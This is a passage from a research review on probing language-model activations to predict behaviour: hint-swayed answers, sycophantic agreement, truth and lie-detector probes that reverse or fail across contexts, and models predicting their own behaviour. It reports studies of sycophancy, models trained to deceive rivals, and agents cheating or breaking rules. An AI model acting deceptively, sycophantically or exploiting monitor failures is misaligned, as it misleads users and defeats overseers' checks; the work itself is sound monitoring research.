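The researchers compared their probes with a monitor, a language model that reads another model's output and looks for problems. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, received the prompt with the hint, the model's full reasoning and final answer, and a description of how the hint worked. It then estimated the probability that the model would have answered differently without the hint.

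To make the comparison fair, the researchers left out the resistant responses, which anyone can identify from the final answer. The probe and the monitor only had to distinguish swayed answers from answers that already agreed. A probe on the activations just before the model wrote its reasoning had about the same AUROC as the monitor. A probe at the end of the reasoning did much better than the monitor for Qwen and Gemma, and slightly better for Llama.

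An early warning system must also handle cases where the model rejects the hint, because nobody can know in advance which cases those will be. When the researchers included them, probes applied before the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, averaged by dataset or by type of hint. The probes are far from perfect, but useful for deciding which responses to check.

The probe has to detect whether the hinted option matches the one the model would have chosen without the hint. This may be why the recursive feature machines mostly did better than linear probes, especially before the reasoning. Suppose there are two options, and the activations represent the hint and the model's own preference as separate numbers, each positive for A and negative for B. The hint and the preference match when the two numbers have the same sign, which a linear probe can't detect because it only computes a weighted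 sum of them. After the reasoning, however, linear probes did better for Llama.

Whether a hint matches the model's preference is also closely related to whether the hint is correct. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly without hints, is then tested with a hint toward each option, and follows every hint. Of the 100 hints that match its original answer, 80 are correct, compared with only 20 of the other 300. Someone with the answer key but no access to the model could guess "swayed" whenever the hint is wrong and achieve an AUROC of 0.87. A probe could therefore do well by detecting that the hinted option is wrong, without detecting any influence from the hint. A stronger monitor than GPT-5-nano, which is a small model, might also beat the probes by solving the questions.

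One way to separate these explanations is to test the probe only on wrong hints. Some of these hints would match errors the model makes anyway and the rest would cause new ones, but an answer key can't distinguish the two.

Removing responses that mention the hint may also have changed the mix of cases. In more recent tests, Claude and other models were more likely to acknowledge following a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. If the three models in the experiment behaved similarly, the filter mainly removed cases in which a model openly followed a wrong hint.

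An operator who can identify the hint can run the model again without it and see whether it changed the answer. Probing the activations before the model starts reasoning takes much less compute than generating a second full response, but it requires access to the activations, which outsiders do not have for the leading proprietary models.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes on instruction-tuned models' activations at the last token before the reasoning. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, and steering the activations along the probes' directions could change the answer. They conclude that these models often settle on an answer before they start to reason. But correctly predicting an answer does not show whether a hint caused the model to choose it.

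### When a model comes to agree with a user

Reasoning models may settle on an answer later. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied how four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters come to agree with a user's wrong suggestion. Three were Llama and Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth was Falcon-H1R.

A wrong suggestion alone seldom changed the models' answers, so Duszenko built longer conversations. In each, a user talks about a personal worry or a lack of confidence, then asks a science question from ARC and suggests a wrong answer. Duszenko first asked the model each question ten times without any conversation and kept only those it answered correctly more than half the time. If the model later agrees with the user, ignorance is unlikely to be the cause.

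One user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks which geological events are most common at tectonic plate boundaries and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favours the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it refers to the village and leans towards the user's answer. The logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by the suggested answer's probability drops from 5.4 to −2.4. A value of zero would mean that the two answers are equally probable.

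To find such sentences systematically, Duszenko resampled the reasoning as Kortukov and colleagues did, with 20 completions from just before each sentence and 20 from just after it. The importance of a sentence s is the difference:

Imp(s) = (share of right answers without s) − (share of right answers with s)

If 16 of 20 completions are right before the sentence and 5 of 20 are right after it, the sentence's importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. Duszenko calls a sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 a sycophantic anchor, and says that it commits the model to agreeing with the user.

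"Commits" is too strong a word. Duszenko found 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 responses from the Llama-based model. Each anchor lowers the share of correct completions by at least 0.5, for a total of at least 731. But the share can fall by at most 1 from the start to the end of a response, or 509 across all the responses. It must therefore have recovered in many of them, so the model was not yet committed.

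Duszenko then trained linear probes to detect the anchors. The probes' accuracy increased from the end of the prompt to the end of the anchor sentence. In a separate test, with a lower importance threshold of 0.2, Duszenko compared the probes with a classifier that used only the words of each sentence. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each of the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

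| Model | Probe, end of prompt | Probe, end of anchor | Probe, threshold 0.2 | Words only, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 55.1% | 72.9% | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 63.2% | 74.1% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 66.7% | 78.4% | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Duszenko concludes from the first two columns that agreement builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it. But the labels describe individual sentences, and a probe at the end of the prompt cannot tell an anchor from another sentence in the same response. Such a probe might still predict quite well whether the final answer will agree with the user, which is closer to what Cox and colleagues predicted. The two results therefore do not contradict each other. A probe trained on the final answers in Duszenko's conversations would be a more direct test.

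### What the words already show

The activation probes beat the words-only classifier by 15 points for Llama and by little or nothing for the two Qwen models, while for Falcon the words-only classifier is almost nine points better. With the stricter threshold of 0.5, the probes lead by 5.1 points for the larger Qwen model and 3.1 for the smaller one. So for most of these models, much of what the probe detects is visible in the text.

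The labels at the lower threshold are unreliable. If half of all completions are correct both before and after a sentence, two samples of 20 completions will still differ in accuracy by at least 0.2 about a quarter of the time. Many sentences labelled as important may therefore have had no effect. This makes a probe accuracy of 92% for Llama surprisingly high.

Duszenko describes splitting the data randomly into training and test sets, and does not mention keeping each conversation in a single set. If sentences from the same conversation appeared in both sets, the probe could partly succeed by recognising the conversation. The words-only classifier could do this too, but activations carry much more information about the earlier conversation than the words of a single sentence.

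Even without such overlap, identifying the question can account for most of a probe's performance. In *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, haliseker trained probes to predict whether a model would flip its answer to a dilemma under pressure. The first probe had an AUROC of 0.788, while predicting from the dilemma's identity alone gave 0.783.

Falcon combines attention with a mechanism that carries information from token to token in a separate internal state. Duszenko suggests that Falcon's signal lies in this state, which the probes did not cover. But the evidence is doubtful, because the probes at three of the later layers may have failed to train. Their balanced accuracy was exactly 50%, the score of a classifier that puts every case in the same class, and in another comparison a probe at one of these layers reached 79%.

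Duszenko also trained small neural networks to predict the logarithm of the probability ratio at the end of each sentence. Their predictions explained 74% of its variation in the Llama-based model and 48% in the smallest Qwen model. These predictions are useful for monitoring because they track how strongly the model favours the user's answer, not only whether it does.

### Right answers that the model does not output

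Duszenko's knowledge check shows that the models could usually give the right answer without pressure, but not that their activations still contain it when they agree with the user. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, tested the third question more directly, using artificial prompts in which a right and a wrong value compete.

In one task, the prompt assigns "apple" to a first key and "banana" to a second, with filler text after each. The filler repeats "banana" 12 times, and the model must then give the first key's value. In another task, the prompt assigns three values in turn to the same key, and the model must give the first value. Karim and colleagues drew the values from about 50 words.

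Researchers trained a linear probe on the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-3B just before it answers, using the correct value as the label regardless of the model's output. They tested the probe on trials in which the model chose a wrong word from the list.

| Task | Length of filler | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on these errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 tokens | 20.0% | 73.9% |
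| Two keys | 512 tokens | 0% | 39.0% |
| First of three values | 256 tokens | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| First of three values | 512 tokens | 0% | 12.4% |

Karim and colleagues compare these figures with 2%, the result of guessing among 50 words, but that baseline is too low. A probe that could detect which two words the prompt had assigned to the keys, but not which word belonged to which key, would be right half of the time, or a third of the time with three words. Only the 73.9% is clearly above what such a probe would score. In that setting, the activations do seem to contain the right word in a usable form while the model outputs another.

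The information also appears late. With two keys and 256 tokens of filler, the probe was 2% accurate on the model's initial vectors, 8% at layer 18 and 74% at the final layer. The right value therefore reaches the answering position, but the model scores its competitor higher.

Karim and colleagues looked for where in the model the competitor comes to score higher than the right value, by replacing parts of the activations with those from a prompt on which the model succeeded. In three models, including an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the outputs of some late attention layers moved the scores towards the right value, while replacing the outputs of some late multilayer perceptrons moved them away from it. No single replacement restored more than 36% of the lost advantage.

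Repeating the right assignment every 128 tokens helped far more. With two keys and 1,024 tokens of filler, it raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. Part of the benefit could come from the repeated format rather than the value. The researchers designed a control with irrelevant statements in the same format, but reported results only for the true ones.

Unlike a misleading passage, these prompts contain the right value. A model that reads that the capital of Australia is Sydney may have to retrieve "Canberra" from its weights, and may never do so if the prompt tells it to answer from the passage. In that case, the knowledge is still in the weights, but a probe can't recover it from that run's activations because it isn't there.

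The paired hint prompts could be used to test this, because the researchers know which option the model chose without the hint for every swayed response. They could train a probe on the activations from the hinted run to predict that original choice. Since a model often chooses the correct option, the probe should also beat a guess based on the answer key, particularly on questions where the model's original choice was wrong. If it did, the activations would still contain information about the model's original answer even though the hint had changed its response.

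## Whether a probe trained in one context works in another

Retraining a probe in a new context can show that the activations still contain the information it detects. An operator who already uses a probe also needs to know whether it works in the new context without retraining.

### Keeping the information but losing the probe

Suppose a researcher supplies a model with true and false answers, and each answer's activation vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The second is 3 if the conversation calls for that answer and −3 if it doesn't. Ordinary questions call for true answers, so true answers have the vector (1, 3) and false ones have (−1, −3). If a user asks the model to answer every question falsely, true answers have the vector (1, −3) and false ones have (−1, 3).

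The table shows the difference-of-averages direction for three sets of training data and the score each direction gives a true answer. A false answer gets the same score with the opposite sign.

| Training data | Direction | True answer, ordinary questions | True answer, user wants falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | (2, 6) | 20 | −16 |
| User wants falsehoods | (2, −6) | −16 | 20 |
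| Both | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The first probe's AUROC falls from 1 to 0 when the user asks for falsehoods, although the first number in each vector still identifies every true answer. A probe retrained only on the new context fails on ordinary questions. Training on both contexts produces a probe that works in both, because the second number no longer helps to predict truth and receives no weight.

### A factuality direction that reverses

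In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found reversals like this in Gemma 3 27B. They used yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. The true answer was "yes" for half of them, so a direction that only detected the word "yes" could not separate true answers from false ones. The researchers gave the model each question with nothing else in the prompt, supplied "yes" and "no" in turn as its reply, and stored the activations at the answer token. They trained a logistic regression on these activations to separate true from false answers, holding out 10% of the questions for testing.

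They summarise the results in a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the classifier's score for answer a to question q before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the true answer and a⁻ the false one, then

margin = Σ over q of [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ]

The margin is positive when true answers score higher overall and negative when false answers do. A uniform shift in the scores cancels out, so it cannot make the margin negative. But the margin is a sum of differences, so a few large ones can outweigh many small ones, and its size depends on the number of questions.

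In the first test, a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers. Two examples follow. In one, the model states that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The margin on held-out questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction trained on ethical questions also reversed, and both results held for Qwen3 14B. Gemma's own accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to 12%.

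Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction tracked the expected behaviour rather than truth, so they trained a new one on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, as in the last row of the table above. True answers scored higher on this direction in both settings, and they used it in all the later experiments.

### Conversations that reverse it again

The new direction still reversed during two longer conversations. In one, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Both were scripts that the researchers placed in Gemma's prompt as if Gemma had written them, though it had not.

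| Questions | Conversation | Accuracy without it | Accuracy after it | Margin after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Consciousness | 99.0% | 95.0% | Positive |
| General facts | Chakras | 99.0% | 95.0% | Positive |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Negative |

The readings reversed only on questions related to the conversation, so a general disturbance of the activations cannot explain the result. The result was similar when Gemma took part in the consciousness conversation itself. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

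Fiction had much less effect. When Gemma's prompt included a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings on that topic barely changed. Readings changed somewhat more when the story was about a language model that had the tested model's name and became conscious.

The effects of steering also depended on the conversation. The researchers steered with a different direction, taken from the token before the answer. Pushing the activations along it made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras asked on their own, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. For questions about consciousness, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. A steering method that works in a short test may therefore do the opposite later in a conversation. But because this direction comes from a different token, the test does not show whether the factuality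 direction influences the model's answers.

### Changed beliefs, roles or fitting answers

The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so the reversals cannot come from a change in beliefs stored in the weights. The model might still form a temporary estimate of what is true, but to explain the reversals, that estimate would have to change with every speaker in the argument.

Lampinen and colleagues favour a second explanation, that the model takes on a role. This fits the switching between speakers and the weak effect of stories, in which the model narrates rather than plays a character. But role-play does not always change a probe's truth readings. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared falsehoods each figure would have believed, such as that light travels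 through an aether, with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected.

Under a system prompt, Llama fully adopted the characters, but its readings for the two kinds of falsehood stayed close together. Training it on 300 in-character answers raised the readings for falsehoods the person believed by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. A more intensive form of character training raised them by 0.12. The largest change, 0.28, came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave much more widely, but it was measured on falsehoods about historical atrocities and so is not directly comparable.

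Sturgeon and colleagues mostly placed the statements in the user's turn, while Lampinen's team placed answers in the model's. This difference is unlikely to explain the different results, because moving the statements to the model's turn changed little. The models, the probes' training data and the length of the conversations also differed.

The third explanation is that the direction always tracked the answer that fits the context rather than truth. Training with opposite-day prompts was meant to rule this out, but it covers only one way a fitting answer can be false. On opposite day, the speaker knows the right answer and reverses it, whereas in the chakras conversation the speaker seems to believe the false view. A direction that tracks what the speaker believes would work on opposite-day prompts but reverse in the chakras conversation.

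von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, showed that some probes behave this way. In one test, the prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply need not agree with Nora. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on true and false statements had an AUROC of 0 on such prompts, so it rated every false answer above every true one. Two other probes scored at least 0.999 on the same model. A reversed reading may therefore depend on how the researchers trained the probe as well as on what happens in the model.

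### When truth and the expected answer separate

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how a truth probe can reverse while the activations still contain the truth. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A code that changes on every trial determines which letter stands for each value, so a probe cannot find the reported value just by predicting the letter.

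Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals the wrong value of a bit every time. A probe trained on ally trials to read the bit's true value had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the true value was still available in them. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from mixing the contexts.

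On ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so training on either label produces the same probe. On rival trials they are always opposite, which means that

AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

The probe scores 0.006 at detecting truth and therefore 0.994 at predicting the expected answer, which is almost perfect. Jayabahu points out that a score far below chance is not evidence that a model has hidden or lost the truth.

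The prompt states the bit, so the second probe may just read a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore also tested prompts that require the model to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In a version of Gemma that had only been instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. This suggests the activations contained a result the model had worked out. However, the model often made mistakes on this task and deceived rivals only part of the time.

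As with Ma and Rui's rhymes, a probe's success in reading information does not show that the model uses it. At one layer of the instructed Gemma, steering along the direction that read the bit best changed the answers less than steering along the ally-trained direction. *When Context Changes* (2026), which probes for the current value of a variable during a dialogue, likewise warns that a probe learns its own way of reading the activations, separate from the model's output layer.

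### What this means for predicting behaviour

If a probe's reading reverses along with the model's answers, the probe no longer identifies the truth but may still predict the model's choice. If the reading keeps tracking the truth, the probe will mispredict the model's choice whenever the model answers incorrectly. On opposite day, Gemma answered only 12% of general questions correctly, so a probe that always picked the true answer would mispredict its choice about 88% of the time. A probe that predicts whether the model will be right may also get worse if it follows the answer the model keeps rather than the true one. Tran's probe of this kind got worse after users objected.

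Jayabahu's game is the closest existing test of this distinction. The reward-trained Gemma always gave rivals the expected answer, so the ally-trained probe also predicted its actual answers, with an AUROC of 0.994. Two other models learned to give rivals the same value every time. The ally-trained probes still tracked the true bit in these models, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969, but they would have predicted behaviour poorly because their scores varied with the bit while the models' answers stayed the same.

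Lampinen's results are less direct, because the researchers supplied the answers and read the activations afterwards. The readings and Gemma's accuracy mostly changed together, but when the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticises its own replies about chakras, the margin on general facts fell even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

None of these studies directly tests whether a probe trained in one context works in another. A direct test would involve training two probes on questions without added text, one to predict the model's choice and one to detect the true option, then applying both unchanged to questions with a misleading passage or conversation added. The two BEATRICE detectors do not provide such a test either, since each was trained for its own setting.

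### Retraining can also mislead

Comparing probes retrained in each context can make it look as if the model changed when it did not. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 instructions to deceive rivals. One probe, trained on ally trials under the first instruction, had AUROCs of 0.875 to 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14. When Jayabahu trained a new probe on ally trials for each instruction, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

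Under one instruction, the old probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080. Both probes were tested on the same activations, so the difference came entirely from the probes. Ordinary validation on ally trials could not have revealed this difference, because both probes were perfect on those trials.

A probe trained in one context can do worse in another than a new probe trained there. A probe trained on both kinds of trial with stated bits scored as low as 0.282 on bits that Gemma had to infer, whereas newly trained probes reached 1.000. Reporting both probes' results for each context would at least show when they disagree.

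### Added passages and the angle between directions

Lampinen's team studied conversations. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how passages change the activations of four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they told the model once to support it and once to refute it, and labelled the two completions true or false. They subtracted the activations before the false completion from those before the true one, which gives a vector v. They did this without a passage (v_nc) and with one (v_c), and calculated the angle between the two vectors:

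θ = arccos( (v_c · v_nc) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_nc‖) )

With the passage added, a probe that points along v_nc measures a gap of ‖v_c‖ cos θ between true and false completions, where θ is the angle between v_nc and v_c. If the two vectors have the same length, an angle of 60° halves the gap, 90° removes it, and a larger angle reverses it.

The angle between the vectors was close to 90 degrees in early layers, shrank in the middle layers, and levelled off or grew again in later layers. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In the final layer of the two larger models, the contradicting passages also turned the vector 12 to 13 degrees more than mismatched passages from the same dataset did.

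It is unclear how much of this concerns truth. For any one statement, v is the difference between the model's activations when it is told to support the statement and when it is told to refute it, with the sign set by whether the statement is true. Changing the truth label would reverse both vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. The angle therefore measures how a passage changes the representation of the choice the model is about to make. This is relevant to probes for behaviour, but Adarsh and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained without passages predicts the choice when a passage is present.

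A truth probe's reading for a statement should change when the context gives evidence about that statement. For example, if a picture's description mentions children playing in water, the statement that the children are wet should become more believable. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that truth probes on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters responded to such premises. But the readings often also changed when they replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters, which should have had no effect.

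### New wording, formats and datasets

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the register (formality or style) of medical questions left the truth direction largely intact, but negation and a change of dataset caused real failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the task affected transfer more than the wording of the prompt did. Under each of five prompt templates, probes transferred well between simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones.

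Prompt layout can be a more serious problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. The probes responded to prompts laid out like benchmark questions, even when prompt lengths matched. Layout stopped affecting them only when the training data varied it independently of whether the model was being tested.

Some apparent failures and successes come from the labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated methods that detect wrong answers without training on labelled examples, so it did not test probe transfer. Many earlier evaluations had labelled answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, the AUROC of one method on Mistral 7B fell from 0.852 to 0.584. ROUGE penalises long answers even when they are right, and wrong answers also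 tended to be longer, so a detector could score well by tracking length. Added context can also change answer length, so with ROUGE labels a probe could seem to improve or fail when only the length has changed.

### What training on mixed contexts repairs

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that probes for unsupported statements did not transfer between tasks, and suggested training on many tasks as a possible fix. There is now evidence that this can work. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B probes trained on one dataset of lies scored as low as 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements, but a probe trained on all the datasets did well on each. This shows that a shared direction exists, though not that the probe would work on a kind of statement missing from its training data. Cho and colleagues' joint training has the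 same limitation.

von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on a context they had not been trained on. They had three models answer questions both as a helpful assistant and as characters with false views, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing was staged. In the original data, the prompt alone reveals which answers are false. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that a probe had to judge the answer itself.

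In a separate format test, the prompt requires a number in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer appears as "[11]", which follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B, the model in Lampinen's main experiments.

| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Format test |
|---|---|---|---|
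| True statements after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.000 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.962 | 0.595 | 0.625 |
| True and false statements | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.035 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.885 | 0.934 | 0.989 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

The first probe appears best only when the two answers follow different prompts. The last probe is the researchers' own. Its training data includes extra questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so the answer that follows instructions is no longer always the true one. In Llama 3.3 70B, adding such questions on the same topics raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.975 after the character's prompt, and from 0.105 to 1.000 on the format test. The first gain is better evidence of transfer because the training data contained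 no such characters, whereas the format test sets truth against instructions in much the same way as the extra questions.

A probe that passes several tests can still fail in a new context. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on the format test and two others, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Lampinen's direction was trained with and without the opposite-day prompt, but it also reversed in a kind of conversation its training had not covered. Von Klinski and colleagues tested their probe only on single questions and answers, so it might fail in those conversations too. Applying it to the chakras script would be a simple way to check.

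Mixed training also needs labelled examples from the contexts where the probe fails. If misleading passages cause the failure, an operator can write some. But if a model has learned to deceive in an unknown situation, the operator has no examples of it until someone catches the model deceiving.

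## Whether a model can report what its activations predict

Anyone can ask a model what it will do, but using a probe requires access to the model's activations. Asking can replace probing only if the model can state the information the probe reads, and often it can't. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared probes on Llama 3.1 8B with the model's own written answers, using three labels that describe what each user query requires. On 29.6% of queries only the probes got all three labels right, and on 3.6% only the model did. The probes had an advantage because they learned from labelled queries, while the model saw only four examples. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a similar gap in games with hidden information, where probes usually estimated the hidden facts more accurately than the model's own statements did.

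Both studies concern facts about the query or the game. In self-prediction, a model instead answers a question about its own behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request. A correct answer does not show that the model used information about itself. Most chat models refuse to explain how to build a bomb, so any of them could correctly predict that another would refuse.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

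The standard test resembles the comparison of self-probes and cross-model probes. Researchers give two models the same evidence about how the first one behaves, then check whether the first model predicts its own behaviour on new prompts better than the second does.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) add the condition that a report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that infers its state from its own output to a patient who reads a thermometer. The patient may correctly report a fever, but anyone else could do the same by reading the thermometer.

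In one study, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models, and did no better than chance on either. The test was hard because a program applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so a model can infer the setting only from the sampled words.

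### Training a model to predict itself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's responses to many prompts, then trained it to answer questions about those responses. For example, if the model completes "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer to "What would be the second character of your response?" is "u". Other questions asked whether the model would give an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking option. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

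The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested it on six others with the same kinds of question. Before training, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 32.6% of the time, about as well as always giving the most common answer. After training, it reached 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B, trained on the same record of GPT-4o's behaviour, reached only 36.6%. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 31.8%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

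Binder and colleagues then changed the behaviour of the trained GPT-4o by training it further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training contained no questions about the model's own behaviour. On new prompts where GPT-4o's response had changed, its self-predictions matched the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If the model had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old response more often than the new one.

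The researchers suggest that the model simulates itself. The question about "Mount" contains the original prompt, so the model can process that prompt much as usual, arrive at "Fuji" internally and then extract the second letter. Another model would have to imitate this with different weights. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such a simulation gives a model access that outsiders lack, but they do not count it as monitoring, because the model need not represent anything about its own internal states. This distinction matters little to an operator who only wants a correct prediction.

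Simulation would also explain where self-prediction failed. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. These properties depend on many tokens that the model has not yet generated. Yet probes on other models have roughly estimated response length from activations on the prompt alone, so a model may be unable to report some of the information that its activations contain.

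Self-prediction also gave no advantage for the kind of behaviour that context most often changes. After training to predict whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would sway its own answers, Llama was right 74.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time.

### Reporting whether memory or context prevails

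Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to report on conflicts between what they learned in training and what a prompt tells them, such as a prompt suggesting that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured from the activations how strongly the model favoured each answer and sorted the cases into three groups. They then showed the model 30 labelled cases and asked it to classify new ones. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time.

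Singh and colleagues repeated the task with probes that received only the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. These probes were right 50% to 57% of the time, which shows that a model could reach such scores without any information about its own activations. The comparison does not show that the models relied on the names, because the probes had more training examples than the models did.

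### Descriptions of AI assistants in general

Without special training, models seem to describe how AI assistants in general behave rather than how they themselves behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured 12 models on nine tests of behaviour, including sycophancy, demographic bias, cheating on tasks and breaking rules while working as an agent. Each test has many conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a right answer in that subject when a user objects. The researchers then asked each model to predict its own rates, and correlated the predicted and actual rates across conditions.

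| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same rates, given to an outside model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
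| Average of what other models predict about themselves from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped modestly, but asking about the model itself did not. The 0.04 is partly due to flat denial. When asked how often it would give in to a user, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject, and such constant answers scored zero. The 0.35 benefits from averaging many models' answers, which removes noise. A fairer comparison tests whether each model's predictions from the exact questions fit its own behaviour better than that of other models. These predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, a difference of only 0.02.

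A small advantage would mean little if all the models behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each test is specific to one model:

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 for which academic subjects are hard for a model, but reached about 0.97 in tests of whether agents follow a company's policy. The agent tests therefore left much more room for self-knowledge. But even the exact questions show only how an agent's task begins, so models in those tests also had to forecast a long interaction.

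When models were given the exact questions, their self-predictions added a little to what could be predicted from other models' behaviour (partial correlation 0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were much stronger than the other models, but their self-reports were only 0.02 better, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate improvement with scale. It also didn't include the strongest models of December 2026.

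### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A model might still be able to report what caused a particular response. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this with behaviours found in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range when explaining a function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. A model that could report the cause should predict that renaming the parameters would change its answer.

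Claude Opus found thousands of such behaviours and ran the experiments. Each question describes an edit to the prompt and asks whether it would change how often the behaviour occurs. The answer is yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if by at most 15. Training on these questions substantially improved models' predictions about themselves. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each trained on 23,944 questions about Qwen, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The result was the same when the questions were about Llama and Qwen was the other model.

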